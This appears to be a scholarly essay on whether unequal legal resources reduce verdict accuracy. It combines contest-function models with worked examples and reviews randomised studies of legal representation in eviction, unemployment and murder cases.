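De Mot and Miceli (2014), in *Comparing All-Or-Nothing and Proportionate Damages*, describe a judge whose decisions would follow this formula with r equal to 1. She begins with an estimate of the probability that the defendant was negligent. The parties don't know her estimate and regard every value as equally likely. She takes the plaintiff's effort multiplied by F as the evidence against the defendant, and the defendant's effort multiplied by 1 − F as the evidence for him. She then updates her estimate by Bayes' rule and finds for the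 plaintiff if negligence now seems more likely than not. She takes the quantity of evidence at face value, even when one side could afford to produce more of it.

Hirshleifer and Osborne judged outcomes by the total cost of litigation, which should be low, and by what they called justice, meaning that the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault. They found that how far a system achieves these aims depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault. In the simplest case, both sides choose their efforts simultaneously and have the same stakes and costs. *Rent Seeking and Bias in Appeals Systems* (Friehe and Wohlschlegel, 2017) restates the result for this case. There is a single equilibrium, a pair of efforts that neither side would want to change alone, in which both sides make equal efforts and the plaintiff wins with probability F. Raising r makes both sides spend more but does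 not change the odds.

Hirshleifer and Osborne also considered lawsuits in which one side commits first and the other responds. In these lawsuits, success may not match fault. When r equals 1 and the plaintiff moves first, a plaintiff whose F is 0.6 wins 75% of the time, because her large early commitment discourages the defendant. A plaintiff whose F is 0.4 wins only 33% of the time.

Justice in this sense differs from accuracy. If F is 0.75 and the plaintiff wins 75% of the time, success matches fault perfectly. Matching them is a sensible aim if the court is dividing a loss between two people who were both careless. But if the plaintiff deserves to win, the same court is wrong one time in four.

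### Unequal effort in a worked example

To measure accuracy, it helps to call the parties right and wrong instead of plaintiff and defendant. In the following illustration, which uses invented numbers, the right side puts in effort x, the wrong side puts in effort y, and

right side's chance = w·xʳ / (w·xʳ + yʳ)

The merit weight, w, is how strongly being right raises a side's odds of winning when effort is equal. It corresponds to F/(1 − F) in the earlier formula, so w = 3 is the same as F = 0.75. With w = 3, r = 1 and equal effort, the side that is right wins three times in four, so accuracy is 75%.

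If one party puts in three times as much effort as the other, it has a 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, chance of winning when it is right. Its opponent has a 3/(3 + 3), or 50%, chance of winning when the opponent is right. If each party is right in half of their disputes, accuracy is the average of these chances, 70%.

| Effort of the better-resourced side, as a multiple of the other's | It wins when it is right | Its opponent wins when right | Accuracy with w = 3 | Merit weight needed to keep accuracy at 75% |
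|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 3 |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 4.1 |
| 9 | 96% | 25% | 61% | 9.4 |

Accuracy falls because extra effort helps a party less when it is already likely to win. A party that is right starts with a 75% chance of winning, and tripling its effort adds 15 percentage points. A party that is wrong starts at 25%, and tripling its effort adds 25 points. Over 100 disputes, the better-resourced side wins an average of 20 more than it would if effort were equal. Of those extra wins, 7.5 correct an error and 12.5 create one. If w stays fixed and each side is right half the time, any inequality of effort lowers accuracy in this model, and extreme inequality brings it close to 50%.

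An imbalance lowers accuracy less if effort matters less. With r at ½, a threefold imbalance lowers accuracy only to about 74%, and it takes a ninefold imbalance to reduce it to 70%.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that each party is right half the time. Suppose that a lender is right in nine disputes out of ten and puts in three times the effort of the borrowers it sues. Accuracy is then 86%, compared with 75% if the efforts were equal. With these numbers, a threefold imbalance improves accuracy whenever the better-resourced side is right in more than 62.5% of cases. But borrowers who do not owe the money fare worse, winning half of their cases instead of three-quarters.

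### What would make inequality harmless

Afrouzi raises the possibility that inequality might correct more errors than it creates. In this example, that can happen only if the extra resources also raise the merit weight, w. Some spending makes a side more persuasive whether or not it is right, while other spending, such as on a DNA test, helps the judge tell who is right. If a threefold imbalance in resources came with an increase in w from 3 to just over 4, the better-resourced side would win 92% of the cases it deserved to win, its opponent would win 58% of the cases it deserved to win, and accuracy would remain at 75%. A larger increase in w would make the unequal court more accurate than the equal one.

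For the richer party's extra spending to restore accuracy, it has to raise w even in cases where that party is wrong. If the spending sharpened the evidence only when the richer party was right, its opponents would still win just 50% of the cases they deserved to win, and the richer party would have to win every case it deserved to win to bring the average back to 75%. A rule that forces a company to hand over its damaging test results might help the judge see the truth when the company is wrong, but a company left to itself has no reason to pay for evidence that would lose it the case.

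Even where w does rise, the gain is a reason to spend more on evidence, not to prefer inequality. With a merit weight of just over 4 and equal effort, accuracy would be about 80%.

Changing the formula is another way to reach Afrouzi's result. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, object that the standard function lets a party with unlimited effort approach certain victory, however weak its case. In their alternative, a fixed fraction of each side's arguments is sound, and the opponent can use the unsound ones to its own advantage. If 90% of the right side's arguments and 60% of the wrong side's are sound, the right side's chance of winning lies between 40% and 90%, however much effort each side makes.

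In the simplest form of the model's function, an imbalance of effort doesn't change accuracy. With equal effort, the right side wins 65% of the time. If one party puts in three times the effort, it wins 77.5% of the cases it deserves to win, and its opponent wins 52.5% of the cases it deserves to win, which still averages 65%. Extra effort raises a party's chance of winning by the same number of percentage points whether its case is good or bad, so the new errors and the corrections cancel out.

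The harm from unequal effort is therefore partly a product of the formula. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) makes a related argument about Tullock's function, economists' default for forty years. In any unequal contest of that type, extra effort by the leading side reduces what the trailing side gains from trying harder. This fits a trial in which the stronger party drowns out the weaker one, but it fits less well when the stronger party's investigation turns up documents that both sides can use. Relying on the 70% figure means assuming that a good case has less to gain from extra effort than a bad one. The assumption is plausible, since a party with a 75% chance has less room to improve than one with a 25% chance, but it needs evidence from real trials.

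### How much each side chooses to spend

So far the model has treated each side's effort as fixed. Real parties choose how much effort to make by considering its cost and what the other side is likely to do.

Suppose that both sides have the same sum V at stake, that r is at most 1, and that a unit of effort costs the right side c and the wrong side k. Write P for the right side's chance of winning. One more unit of effort by the right side raises P by r·P·(1 − P)/x, and one more unit by the wrong side lowers it by r·P·(1 − P)/y. Each side adds effort until the last unit costs exactly what it adds to the side's expected result, so

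c·x = r·P·(1 − P)·V = k·y

The two sides therefore spend the same amount of money, and the ratio of their efforts, x/y, equals k/c, the inverse of the ratio of their costs. A side that can produce argument at a third of its opponent's cost will produce three times as much. De Mot and Miceli derive the same relation for r equal to 1. If r were well above 1, the weaker side might do better to spend nothing, and there might be no equilibrium in which both sides spend the same amount.

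Costs affect the odds only through their ratio, so if both sides' costs fall by the same proportion, the odds don't change. Take a dispute over £100,000, with w = 3 and r = 1, in which a page of competent argument costs either side £50. Each side spends £18,750 and files 375 pages, and the right side wins 75% of the time. If the cost of a page drops to 50 pence for both, each side spends the same amount but files 37,500 pages. The court then receives 75,000 pages instead of 750 and is no more likely to reach the right answer. This optimistically assumes that the judge can read them all. If new technology cuts one side's costs by a larger proportion than the other's, the odds shift towards that side.

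The side that is right may also have lower costs. De Mot and Miceli point out that a genuine-looking document is usually cheaper to produce when it is genuine, and that consistent testimony is cheaper when it is true. If argument cost the wrong side twice as much as the right side, the right side would put in twice as much effort as the wrong side and win 86% of the time instead of 75%. With r equal to 1, this has the same effect as doubling the merit weight.

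In this model, a rich party spends no more than a poor one, because a sensible litigant bases spending on the stakes rather than on wealth. Any imbalance must therefore have a more specific cause than wealth alone.

The sides can be unequal because one can argue more cheaply, for example a company that has its own lawyers and has fought the same kind of case many times. Zhou's *In Litigation* (2007) studied contests with unequal costs and concluded that moderate asymmetry may improve access to justice. In the £100,000 dispute, a threefold cost advantage lowers the two sides' combined spending from £37,500 to an average of £34,000, because a one-sided contest gives both parties less reason to fight. But it also cuts what a good claim is worth to the disadvantaged party after costs, from £56,250 to £25,000.

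Unequal stakes have a similar effect. If costs are equal, each side's effort is proportional to its stake, so a bank that expects a thousand similar claims if it loses will fight harder than the one customer suing it. Fee arrangements can also make stakes unequal. For *Expert Asymmetry*, Callister, Granato and Pang collected a decade of data on American securities class actions, in which investors sue a company together. The investors' lawyers typically work for a share of the award. Using a model they built to explain the data, they argue that defendants will systematically spend more on expert witnesses when the plaintiffs' lawyers must pay for experts upfront. In this section's simple model, a lawyer who bears all the costs and keeps 30% of the award has 30% of the client's stake, and puts in 30% of the defendant's effort. Accuracy then falls to about 69%, even if the investors are far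 from poor.

The most familiar source of inequality is a party who cannot afford to spend what the case is worth. Suppose one side can raise only £5,000 for the £100,000 dispute and the other side knows it. If the richer party is right, it spends about £11,200 and wins 87% of the time. If it is wrong, it has to work harder, so it spends about £23,700, and the poorer party wins only 39% of the cases she deserves to win. Overall, the party in the right wins about 63% of the time. If the cost of argument falls equally for both sides, the poorer party is no better off, because her opponent's money also buys more pages.

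The structure of a court system can also lead the party with the better case to put in more effort than its opponent. Friehe and Wohlschlegel added an appeal to the contest and assumed that the trial verdict influences the appeal court. The party with the stronger case then has more to gain from winning the trial, because its win leads to a one-sided and therefore cheap appeal, while a win for the party with the weaker case leads to a close and expensive one. If the merits and the trial verdict count equally on appeal, r is 1, every case goes to appeal and there are no court fees, a party with a 75% case puts in five units of effort at trial for every three from its opponent and ultimately wins 79% of the time.

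### What the model leaves out

Because only the ratio of efforts matters, the model ignores whether those efforts are adequate. Two sides that file one page each produce the same accuracy as two that file a thousand each. Agmon's two neighbours without a surveyor would get as accurate a result as two rich ones. Wertheimer's levelling down would therefore not reduce accuracy, however low the level, but only because the formula assumes this. A more realistic model would let the merit weight fall when neither side has the resources to bring out the facts.

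The calculations also assume that each party pays its own costs, as is usual in the United States. In England the loser normally pays the winner's costs. Osório and Luppi explain that under the English rule, the standard function with r equal to 1 predicts that each side will raise its effort without limit, since the other side may end up paying. The possible loss becomes so large that no case reaches trial. Since cases do reach trial in England, the standard function needs a much lower r, or a different form, to describe English litigation.

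The judge in these models only applies the formula. Friehe and Wohlschlegel follow the usual practice of treating courts as "black boxes" that turn merits and efforts into probabilities. A judge who knew that one side had put in three times the effort could give each of its arguments a third of the usual weight, and accuracy in the example would return to 75%. But she would need to know the ratio and to recognise when a case was long because the facts required it.

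Most of these models also leave out settlement or allow only a crude form of it. In a 2018 revision of their paper, Friehe and Wohlschlegel let the defendant avoid court only by paying the whole claim, a choice they attribute to technical convenience. Real parties bargain over the amount, and an imbalance at trial affects the bargain. In the £100,000 dispute, a plaintiff who is right and evenly matched should accept no less than £56,250, and the defendant should offer no more than £93,750, since those are their expected results from a trial. If the defendant can argue at a third of her cost, the settlement range drops to between £25,000 and £75,000.

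Settlement also changes which disputes a court decides. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews the debate that George Priest and Benjamin Klein began in 1984, when they hypothesized that litigated disputes are neither a random nor a representative sample of all disputes. They also predicted, more controversially, that under certain conditions plaintiffs will tend to win about half of all trials, whatever the legal standard. If parties settle the cases whose outcome they can foresee, including those where one side is sure to be overwhelmed, the remaining trials could show fairly even win rates between very unequal opponents.

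## What happens when one side has the better lawyer

Much of the stronger side's advantage arises outside the courtroom, as the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). Galanter divided litigants into one-shotters, who seldom go to court, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases. Divorcing spouses, people injured in car accidents and criminal defendants are usually one-shotters, while insurers, finance companies and prosecutors are repeat players. A single case matters little to a repeat player, but a one-shotter may have everything at stake, or may have a claim too small to justify the cost of enforcing it.

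### Advantages outside the courtroom

Galanter listed nine advantages of repeat players, most of which have little to do with how well anyone argues before a judge.

Repeat players can prepare for a dispute before it arises. A landlord who writes the lease, takes the deposit and keeps the rent ledger will have the documents ready when a tenant stops paying. Each new case is also cheap to start, because the landlord's lawyers have made the same arguments before. In the contest model, this is a cost advantage.

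Regular users of a court also get to know its staff. Galanter cites the political scientist Herbert Jacob's account of a court where creditors collected debts from people's wages. The clerk arranged the calendar so that one or two of the heaviest users appeared each day. Jacob saw no other favouritism, but noticed that the clerk was more receptive to the creditor's version of events than to the debtor's, because the clerk knew only the creditor.

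Size helps in negotiation too. An insurer that defends thousands of claims can spread its risk across many trials, while an injured driver may take a low offer because she can't risk getting nothing. The insurer also has a reputation to protect, which makes its threats believable. One-shotters have one offsetting strength, which is that they can threaten to fight to the end, whatever the expense, because they will never deal with this opponent again. The threat works only if they have the money and the other side believes them.

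Several of the advantages Galanter describes come from shaping the law itself. Repeat players can lobby for better rules, and they can choose which disputes become precedents by settling the unpromising ones and fighting the rest. Galanter quotes Stewart Macaulay's study of American car manufacturers, which faced a series of lawsuits from dealers they had dropped. The dealers usually just wanted the money, but a manufacturer could sensibly spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because a favourable ruling would guide every later case.

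This advantage would survive even in a court that decided every case correctly, because the law could still gradually come to favour the parties that had chosen which cases the court heard.

Repeat players can also better ensure that rules in their favour take effect. One-shotters may gain little even when they win. A 1971 survey of consumers who had won in New York City's small claims court found that almost a third had been unable to collect.

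### What win rates show

Galanter presented his essay as a set of conjectures, and he noted that repeat players are not always rich. The figures then available fitted his account. Craig Wanner had analysed 7,900 civil cases in three American cities and found that businesses and government bodies brought almost six in ten of them and won more often than individual plaintiffs. Individuals were the defendants in two-thirds of all cases.

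The US Supreme Court offers a test because both sides there normally have capable lawyers. According to Robert Scigliano's figures, which Galanter reports, the federal government appealed about a tenth of the defeats it could have taken to the Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, only slightly more than the two-thirds that appellants generally won. But it also won 56% of the cases in which it was defending a lower court's judgment, although parties in that position usually lost about two-thirds of the time.

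Scigliano attributed the government's success to its lawyers' expertise, the trust they had built with the justices, and the justices' agreement with the government on doctrine. Opponents appealed half of their defeats, so their appeals may also have been weaker. Win rates alone cannot separate these explanations.

Comparing people who had lawyers with people who didn't is hardly more reliable. Greiner and Pattanayak, in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), reviewed dozens of such comparisons in American civil cases and found nearly all of them untrustworthy. Lawyers may turn away weak cases, determined clients may be more likely to find a lawyer, and judges may appoint one with the likely outcome in mind. Any of these would make the two groups differ before a lawyer had done anything. Greiner and Pattanayak thought only two earlier studies were credible, and both had chosen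 at random who was offered a lawyer.

### Tenants in New York

*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports one of the two. New York City's Housing Court mostly hears landlords' claims to evict tenants for unpaid rent. According to one 1993 estimate, 98% of landlords there had a lawyer, but only 12% of tenants did.

Between September 1993 and June 1994, a paralegal approached tenants queuing at the Manhattan court who had no lawyer and were poor enough to qualify for legal aid. A legal aid lawyer interviewed those who were interested, checked that a lawyer could help them, and then opened a numbered envelope. Half the envelopes assigned the tenant to a volunteer lawyer, and half sent the tenant back to their place in the queue. Seron and colleagues followed 134 tenants in each group through the court's records.

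The court entered judgments against 32% of the tenants assigned to a lawyer and 52% of those who went back to the queue without one. Tenants assigned to a lawyer were also less likely to miss their hearing or otherwise default (16% compared with 28%), and more likely to leave with an agreement that the landlord would make repairs or reduce the rent.

These figures understate how much a lawyer helped the tenants who had one. Legal aid staff at first sorted some cases into categories that needed only advice or a paralegal, and only 56% of the tenants assigned to a lawyer received one. In the other group, 4% found their own. After adjusting for this, Seron and colleagues estimated that 22% of represented tenants had judgments against them, compared with 51% of unrepresented ones, a difference of 29 points. The simplest adjustment, dividing the 20-point gap between the groups by the 52-point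 gap in representation, gives an effect of about 38 points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The volunteers came mostly from corporate law firms and had no background in housing law, although experienced legal aid lawyers supervised them closely. The court had also sent all the cases to three judges with a reputation for fairness and for helping tenants without lawyers. Specialists appearing before less helpful judges might have made a bigger difference. But the project had picked cases where a lawyer seemed likely to help, so the average tenant might gain less from having one.

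Later evidence from the same city suggests that the benefit extended beyond a small project. *The effects of legal representation on tenant outcomes in housing court* used court data from 2016 to 2019 and the gradual introduction of free lawyers for tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line. Tenants who gained a lawyer were less likely to lose possession in a judgment, owed less and faced fewer eviction warrants.

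In *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024) studied how landlords responded to the same programme and found that advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years. The increase does not show whether tenants deserved their extra victories, because landlords' costs would rise whether lawyers helped tenants avoid rent they owed or made landlords prove claims they had previously won because tenants did not respond.

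### Trials that found little or no benefit

Two trials of legal help in Massachusetts eviction cases produced different results. Both compared an offer of full representation with more limited legal help, so neither compared having a lawyer with having no legal help.

In *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012), Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy randomised which occupants in a Housing Court received an offer of full representation from a legal aid lawyer and which received a referral to a "lawyer for the day", who helps people at the courthouse. The sample was 184 cases, according to *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. The researchers found no statistically significant benefit from the offer of full representation in who kept the home, how much money changed hands or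 how much work the case made for the court.

In the other trial, in a District Court, Greiner and colleagues compared full representation with help preparing the written answer and the requests for the landlord's documents. About two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others.

Greiner and Pattanayak had meanwhile run a trial of legal help in disputes over unemployment benefits. In Massachusetts, a state official first decides whether an unemployed worker qualifies. If the worker or the employer disputes the ruling, an administrative law judge, who works for the benefits system rather than the ordinary courts, hears the evidence afresh. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, an office run by law students under faculty supervision, represented workers at these hearings but had more requests than it could handle. Between 2008 and 2010,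 the researchers randomised which of 207 callers received an offer of help.

Workers with an offer won 76% of the time and those without one won 72%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Based on the randomisation alone, the data are consistent with anything from a 6-point fall in the chance of winning to a 16-point rise. Fairly mild statistical modelling lowers the upper end to 9 points. A modest benefit is still possible, but an effect as large as the one in New York is very unlikely.

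The offer did delay the decision by about two weeks. In about a third of cases the official had wrongly refused benefits and the worker would eventually have won, so many of these workers probably waited longer for their money because of the offer. Greiner and Pattanayak concluded that the callers might have been better off financially without it.

Their trial measured the effect of an offer of representation from one office, not the effect of having a lawyer. The Bureau gave the people it turned away the names of other organisations, and some found representation elsewhere. The researchers could not firmly conclude whether using a representative raised the chance of winning.

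### Defenders in Philadelphia and Las Vegas

Defendants in serious criminal cases almost always have a lawyer, so the best criminal studies compare one lawyer with another. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, used a Philadelphia rule for assigning lawyers to poor defendants charged with murder. From April 1993, a court clerk sent every fifth such defendant to the Defender Association, a non-profit public defender organisation. Judges appointed private lawyers, paid by the county, for the rest.

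The Association put two lawyers on each case, with investigators and social workers as needed, and paid them all salaries. It had its own fund for expert witnesses, while appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for the money. Appointed lawyers received a flat fee for preparation, however much they did, and could earn as much from five days of trial as from all the work before it. There was no limit on how many cases they could take.

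Anderson and Heaton examined 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Life sentences went to 19.5% of the defendants whom the clerk sent to the Association and 26.2% of the rest. That gap understates the lawyers' effect because many defendants later changed lawyers, often because the Association had a conflict of interest. At the formal arraignment, the Association represented 59% of the defendants sent to it and 16% of the rest, a difference of about 44 points. Dividing the gap in life sentences by that difference gives an estimated reduction of about 15 points in the chance of a life sentence for defendants the Association represented.

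After further adjusting for the defendants' records and charges, Anderson and Heaton estimated that an Association lawyer cut the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%, or 2.6 years. They also estimated a 19% lower chance of a murder conviction, but this figure is less secure than the others because it was statistically significant only after the adjustments. The fall in life sentences remained large and significant in every version of the analysis, including one that compared defendants accused in the same case.

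The type of lawyer made no clear difference to whether a defendant was convicted of at least one charge, as about 80% of both groups were. Association clients pleaded guilty in 38% of cases, compared with 28% for clients of appointed lawyers, so part of the benefit may have come from bargaining for a lesser charge where an appointed lawyer would have gone to trial.

When Anderson and Heaton analysed the same defendants with the methods of older, non-random studies, the apparent reduction in life sentences shrank from 16 percentage points to less than 5. In this court, those methods would have missed most of the difference between the lawyers.

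The Philadelphia result reflects differences in money, staff and working conditions as well as skill. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, came closer to isolating skill by comparing lawyers within one office. The public defender's office for Clark County, Nevada, assigned felony cases to its lawyers at random. The study covered 76 lawyers and 11,866 cases that began between 2003 and 2005.

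Defendants whose lawyer ranked at the 90th percentile went to prison or jail 14 percentage points less often than those whose lawyer ranked at the 10th, and their expected sentences were 1.2 months shorter. Each lawyer handled only about 156 cases on average, so luck can exaggerate the gaps between lawyers, and lasting differences in skill may be smaller. In a more stable comparison, based on experience, lawyers with ten years in the office reduced the average length of incarceration by 17% relative to lawyers in their first year there. The rank of a lawyer's law school made no detectable difference.

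All the lawyers in the Las Vegas office worked for the same employer and drew clients from the same pool, yet the lawyer a defendant happened to get still affected the sentence. So equal funding for the two sides would leave some inequality between advocates, as Thomas said of barristers and pupils.

### Why the effects differ

The four civil trials differed in how people reached the lawyers and in what the comparison group received.

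| Trial | How people reached the programme | What the comparison group had | People offered a lawyer, against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Housing Court | Staff approached them in the queue | No lawyer from the project | Judgments against 32%, against 52% |
| Massachusetts District Court | Staff sought them out and screened cases | Help with written answers and document requests | About two-thirds kept their homes, against one-third |
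| Massachusetts Housing Court | They contacted the programme | A lawyer for the day | No clear difference |
| Massachusetts unemployment hearings | They telephoned the office | Names of other organisations | 76% won, against 72% |

Having a lawyer made a large difference where the programme sought out clients, but no clear difference where clients had to find the programme themselves. Greiner and Pattanayak suggest that people who can identify a legal aid office and telephone it soon after an adverse ruling may also be able to gather their papers and tell their story to a judge. The people who would gain most from a lawyer may never call one. With only four trials, however, this pattern could easily have another explanation.

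One possible explanation is the lawyers' style. Greiner and colleagues describe the District Court lawyers as aggressive and confrontational, and the Housing Court lawyers as dealmakers. A lawyer for the day can probably negotiate a deal almost as well as a lawyer who has had the case for weeks, but cannot mount a sustained fight.

The judge's behaviour is another possible explanation. At the unemployment hearings, the administrative law judge asked many of the questions and the student asked the rest. Greiner and Pattanayak raise the possibility that some workers would win alone and lose with a representative, because a judge who actively questions witnesses for an unassisted worker may ask less once a lawyer appears. An active judge can't be the whole explanation, since the New York court had chosen its three judges partly for their willingness to help. There may have been more for a lawyer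 to find in New York's rent rules and welfare payments than in a dispute about why somebody left a job.

The value of a lawyer also depends on whether the opponent has one. Most New York landlords did, so a tenant's lawyer removed an imbalance that the landlord could otherwise exploit. An employer at an unemployment hearing might not send a lawyer, or even attend. The Harvard students sometimes asked the worker to request the employer's file, because a letter from a legal office could remind the employer of the hearing and prompt it to bring a lawyer. If one side's lawyer tends to prompt the other side to hire one, some of the benefit will disappear.

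Whether delay helps or hurts depends on who is waiting. Cases in the New York trial took about 111 days when the tenant had been assigned to a lawyer and 82 days otherwise. An extra month at home may be worth a good deal to a tenant who would otherwise have to leave, although the landlord may receive no rent for it. Two more weeks without benefits plainly hurts an unemployed worker.

### Wins and accuracy

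All of these studies measure results for the client rather than accuracy, because none of the researchers knew which tenants, workers or defendants deserved to win.

Seron and colleagues describe the effect of lawyers as "independent of the merits of the case". Random assignment supports this in one sense, because the two groups of tenants had equally good cases on average, so better cases cannot explain why tenants with lawyers got better results. But the phrase could also mean that lawyers helped deserving and undeserving tenants alike, which the trial cannot show.

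Afrouzi's question about extra wins therefore remains open. If lawyers prevented 20 judgments for every 100 tenants, the court's records would be the same whether 15 of those 20 tenants had a good defence or only 5 did. Accuracy would rise by 10 percentage points in the first case and fall by 10 points in the second.

Random assignment does, however, make it possible to estimate a minimum number of errors. If the two groups had equally good cases, about the same share of tenants in each deserved a judgment against them. But the court entered judgments against 52% of the tenants who were not assigned a lawyer and 32% of those who were. If 52% was the right share, the court let off at least 20 in every 100 tenants who were assigned a lawyer. If 32% was right, it wrongly ruled against at least 20 in every 100 of the others. If the right share was in between, the court made errors in both groups,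 but they still add up to at least 20 for every 200 tenants, so overall accuracy could be no higher than 90%. With only 134 tenants in each group, chance could account for more than half of the gap, so the minimum might be closer to 8 errors than 20 for every 200 tenants.

This reasoning assumes that each case had a right answer before the lawyer arrived, but some of the lawyers' work changed the answer. If a lawyer persuaded the welfare agency to pay a tenant's arrears, the landlord no longer had a claim for unpaid rent, and a judgment that would have been correct before the payment might have been wrong afterward.

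Anderson and Heaton make a similar point about Philadelphia when they call the effect of the lawyer "noise". They argue that under almost any theory of punishment, a sentence should depend on the offender and perhaps on the need to deter crime, not on who defended the case. Comparable defendants received life sentences at very different rates, so the court must have given at least some of them the wrong sentence. But the numbers do not show whether the Association's clients escaped life sentences they deserved or the appointed lawyers' clients received ones they did not.

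What the lawyers did is better evidence of accuracy than how often they won. Legal aid staff told Seron and colleagues that the tenants' lawyers worked out how much rent was owed, claimed reductions where the landlord had failed to make repairs, dealt with the welfare agency and negotiated time to pay. The first two tasks bring out facts that bear directly on who should win. The fall in defaults also suggests more accurate outcomes, since a tenant who fails to appear can lose without a judge considering the merits. Accuracy probably rose in the New York trial, though extra time to pay may have helped tenants who had no defence.

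The Philadelphia evidence is more mixed. Investigators and experts can reveal that a defendant is innocent or less culpable than he seems, and the appointed lawyers had poor incentives to investigate. But skilled bargaining can also get a guilty client a lighter sentence than the facts warrant. In Las Vegas, Abrams and Yoon found signs that differences in plea bargaining explained part of the variation between lawyers. They measured incarceration and sentence length, and it is hard to say what the correct outcome would have been for either.

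### Designs that could measure accuracy

To measure accuracy, researchers need some way of judging the merits that does not depend on the lawyers whose effect they are studying.

Exonerations reveal wrong verdicts for a small group of defendants. If DNA later proves that a convicted man was innocent, researchers can ask what sort of lawyer he had. Anderson and Heaton cite a 2005 study in which Talia Harmon and William Lofquist compared exonerated prisoners with executed prisoners whom they considered innocent, and found evidence that the lawyers' skill had affected the result. But an exoneration usually requires surviving evidence and somebody to pursue it, so a count of exonerations misses many wrongful convictions, as well as every guilty person who was acquitted. Researchers could reduce the first problem by starting from a random assignment of lawyers like Philadelphia's, following both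 groups of convicted defendants for decades and reinvestigating each case with the same effort, but they would still have few exonerations to compare.

Appeals are more common but a poorer guide. An appeal court generally works from the trial record, which won't include testimony from an important witness the lawyer never found. The losing side also needs money and advice to appeal. If researchers measured errors by counting reversals, a court that wrongly ruled against people too poor to appeal would appear very accurate.

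A completely fresh hearing avoids some of these difficulties. The unemployment judges heard evidence again instead of reviewing the first official's reasoning, and Greiner and Pattanayak treated the eventual reversal of a refusal as a sign that the refusal had been wrong. This approach is reasonable where the second hearing is more thorough, but it does not test whether the second decision was correct, or whether having a lawyer made a correct decision more likely.

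Greiner and Pattanayak also propose treating the result people get with competent counsel, perhaps on both sides, as a stand-in for the right one. A court would then be accurate to the extent that people without lawyers got the same results as people with them. This benchmark would help an official decide where to spend a legal aid budget, but it cannot settle whether evenly matched advocates lead to the truth, because it assumes that they do. Equal sides can still produce wrong answers, as they do in the contest model, and the benchmark would count those errors as correct.

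Blind expert review would be more independent. Experienced judges could read each case without knowing who had a lawyer or who won, and decide who should have won. They would need more than the court file, since the better-resourced side probably put more into it. In a randomised trial in housing court, investigators could inspect every apartment and reconstruct every rent account before anyone knew which tenants would get a lawyer. Seron and colleagues suggested inspecting the apartments afterwards, to learn whether landlords had made the agreed repairs. An earlier inspection would show which tenants had a good defence.

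If lawyers raise the success rate of tenants with a good defence much more than that of tenants without one, they make the court more accurate. If they help both groups equally, the effect on accuracy depends on how many tenants are in each.

The Harvard trial nearly collected the data this test requires. After each intake interview, the student rated the strength of the case from one to five. Greiner and Pattanayak used the ratings to check that the groups were similar and to refine their estimates, which barely changed. They suspect that a telephone interview may not reveal much about which cases a representative would affect. An independent investigation might reveal more, but the trial would also need far more than 207 cases to compare the effect of representation on strong and weak claims.

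No trial described here randomised lawyers on both sides, so the trials cannot separate the effect of parity from that of adequate representation. A tenant who gains a lawyer against a represented landlord becomes both adequately represented and more evenly matched. To separate the two effects, researchers could recruit disputes in which each party already had one competent lawyer, then give a second lawyer and an investigator to one side, to both sides or to neither. If Agmon is right, accuracy should fall when only one side receives the extra help, even though the other still has a competent lawyer. If adequate representation is enough, accuracy should stay about the same.

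## What a judge or jury can correct

An imbalance between advocates need not make verdicts less accurate if the person deciding the case can correct for it. A judge might help the weaker party, treat a party's silence as a sign of a weak case, or give less weight to the more skilful advocate's arguments. But doing any of these well requires information that a passive judge often lacks.

### Helping the weaker party

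American judges read the filings of self-represented litigants generously. In *Haines v Kerner* (1972), an Illinois prisoner sued over injuries he said he suffered in solitary confinement, where he had to sleep on the cell floor with only blankets. The lower courts dismissed his claim before he could offer any evidence. The Supreme Court revived it, holding his complaint to "less stringent standards" than a lawyer's.

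A generous reading can save a good claim from bad drafting, but it doesn't supply evidence. The Court has also limited how much judges must help litigants who have no lawyer. In *McNeil v United States* (1993), it refused to excuse one such litigant, a prisoner, for suing the government before completing the required administrative claim. In *Pliler v Ford* (2004), it said trial judges have no obligation to act as counsel or paralegal to these litigants.

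Many judges say they also compensate when both parties have lawyers but one is better. *What Judges Think of the Quality of Legal Representation* (Posner and Yoon, 2011) reports a survey of 666 state and federal judges. The judges saw significant disparities between opposing lawyers in 20% to 40% of their criminal cases, and greater disparities in civil ones. Most said they did extra research to compensate. Most also thought that, other things being equal, jurors tend to favour the party with the better lawyer.

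Posner and Yoon think this difference may help explain why judges and juries sometimes disagree. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's classic study of more than 3,500 American criminal trials found that the judge agreed with the jury's verdict about 75% of the time. Judge and jury should reach the same result when the better lawyer also has the better case, but when the better lawyer has the weaker case, the jury may follow the lawyer while the judge's own research leads her to decide on the merits.

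The survey shows what judges believe they do, which may differ from what they actually do. Posner and Yoon report that 52% of the federal judges and 37% of the state judges replied, and nobody compared their answers with their decisions. The studies that used random assignment suggest that judges compensate only partly, if at all. Similar defendants in Philadelphia and Las Vegas received different sentences depending on who defended them, and New York tenants without lawyers did much worse even before judges chosen for their helpfulness. Extra research also takes time, and it mostly fills gaps in the law, such as a missed precedent, because a judge working at her desk is unlikely to find a missed eyewitness.

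Agmon describes this kind of help as a "reimbursement" of the poorer party for the richer one's advantage, and he objects to it. Jurors lack the legal expertise to improve either party's arguments. A judge has it, but if she argues for one party she does the advocate's job as well as her own, and Fuller's defence of the system depended on keeping those jobs separate. If accurate verdicts require the judge to get involved, Agmon thinks she would probably do better leading the investigation openly than giving vague help from a passive role.

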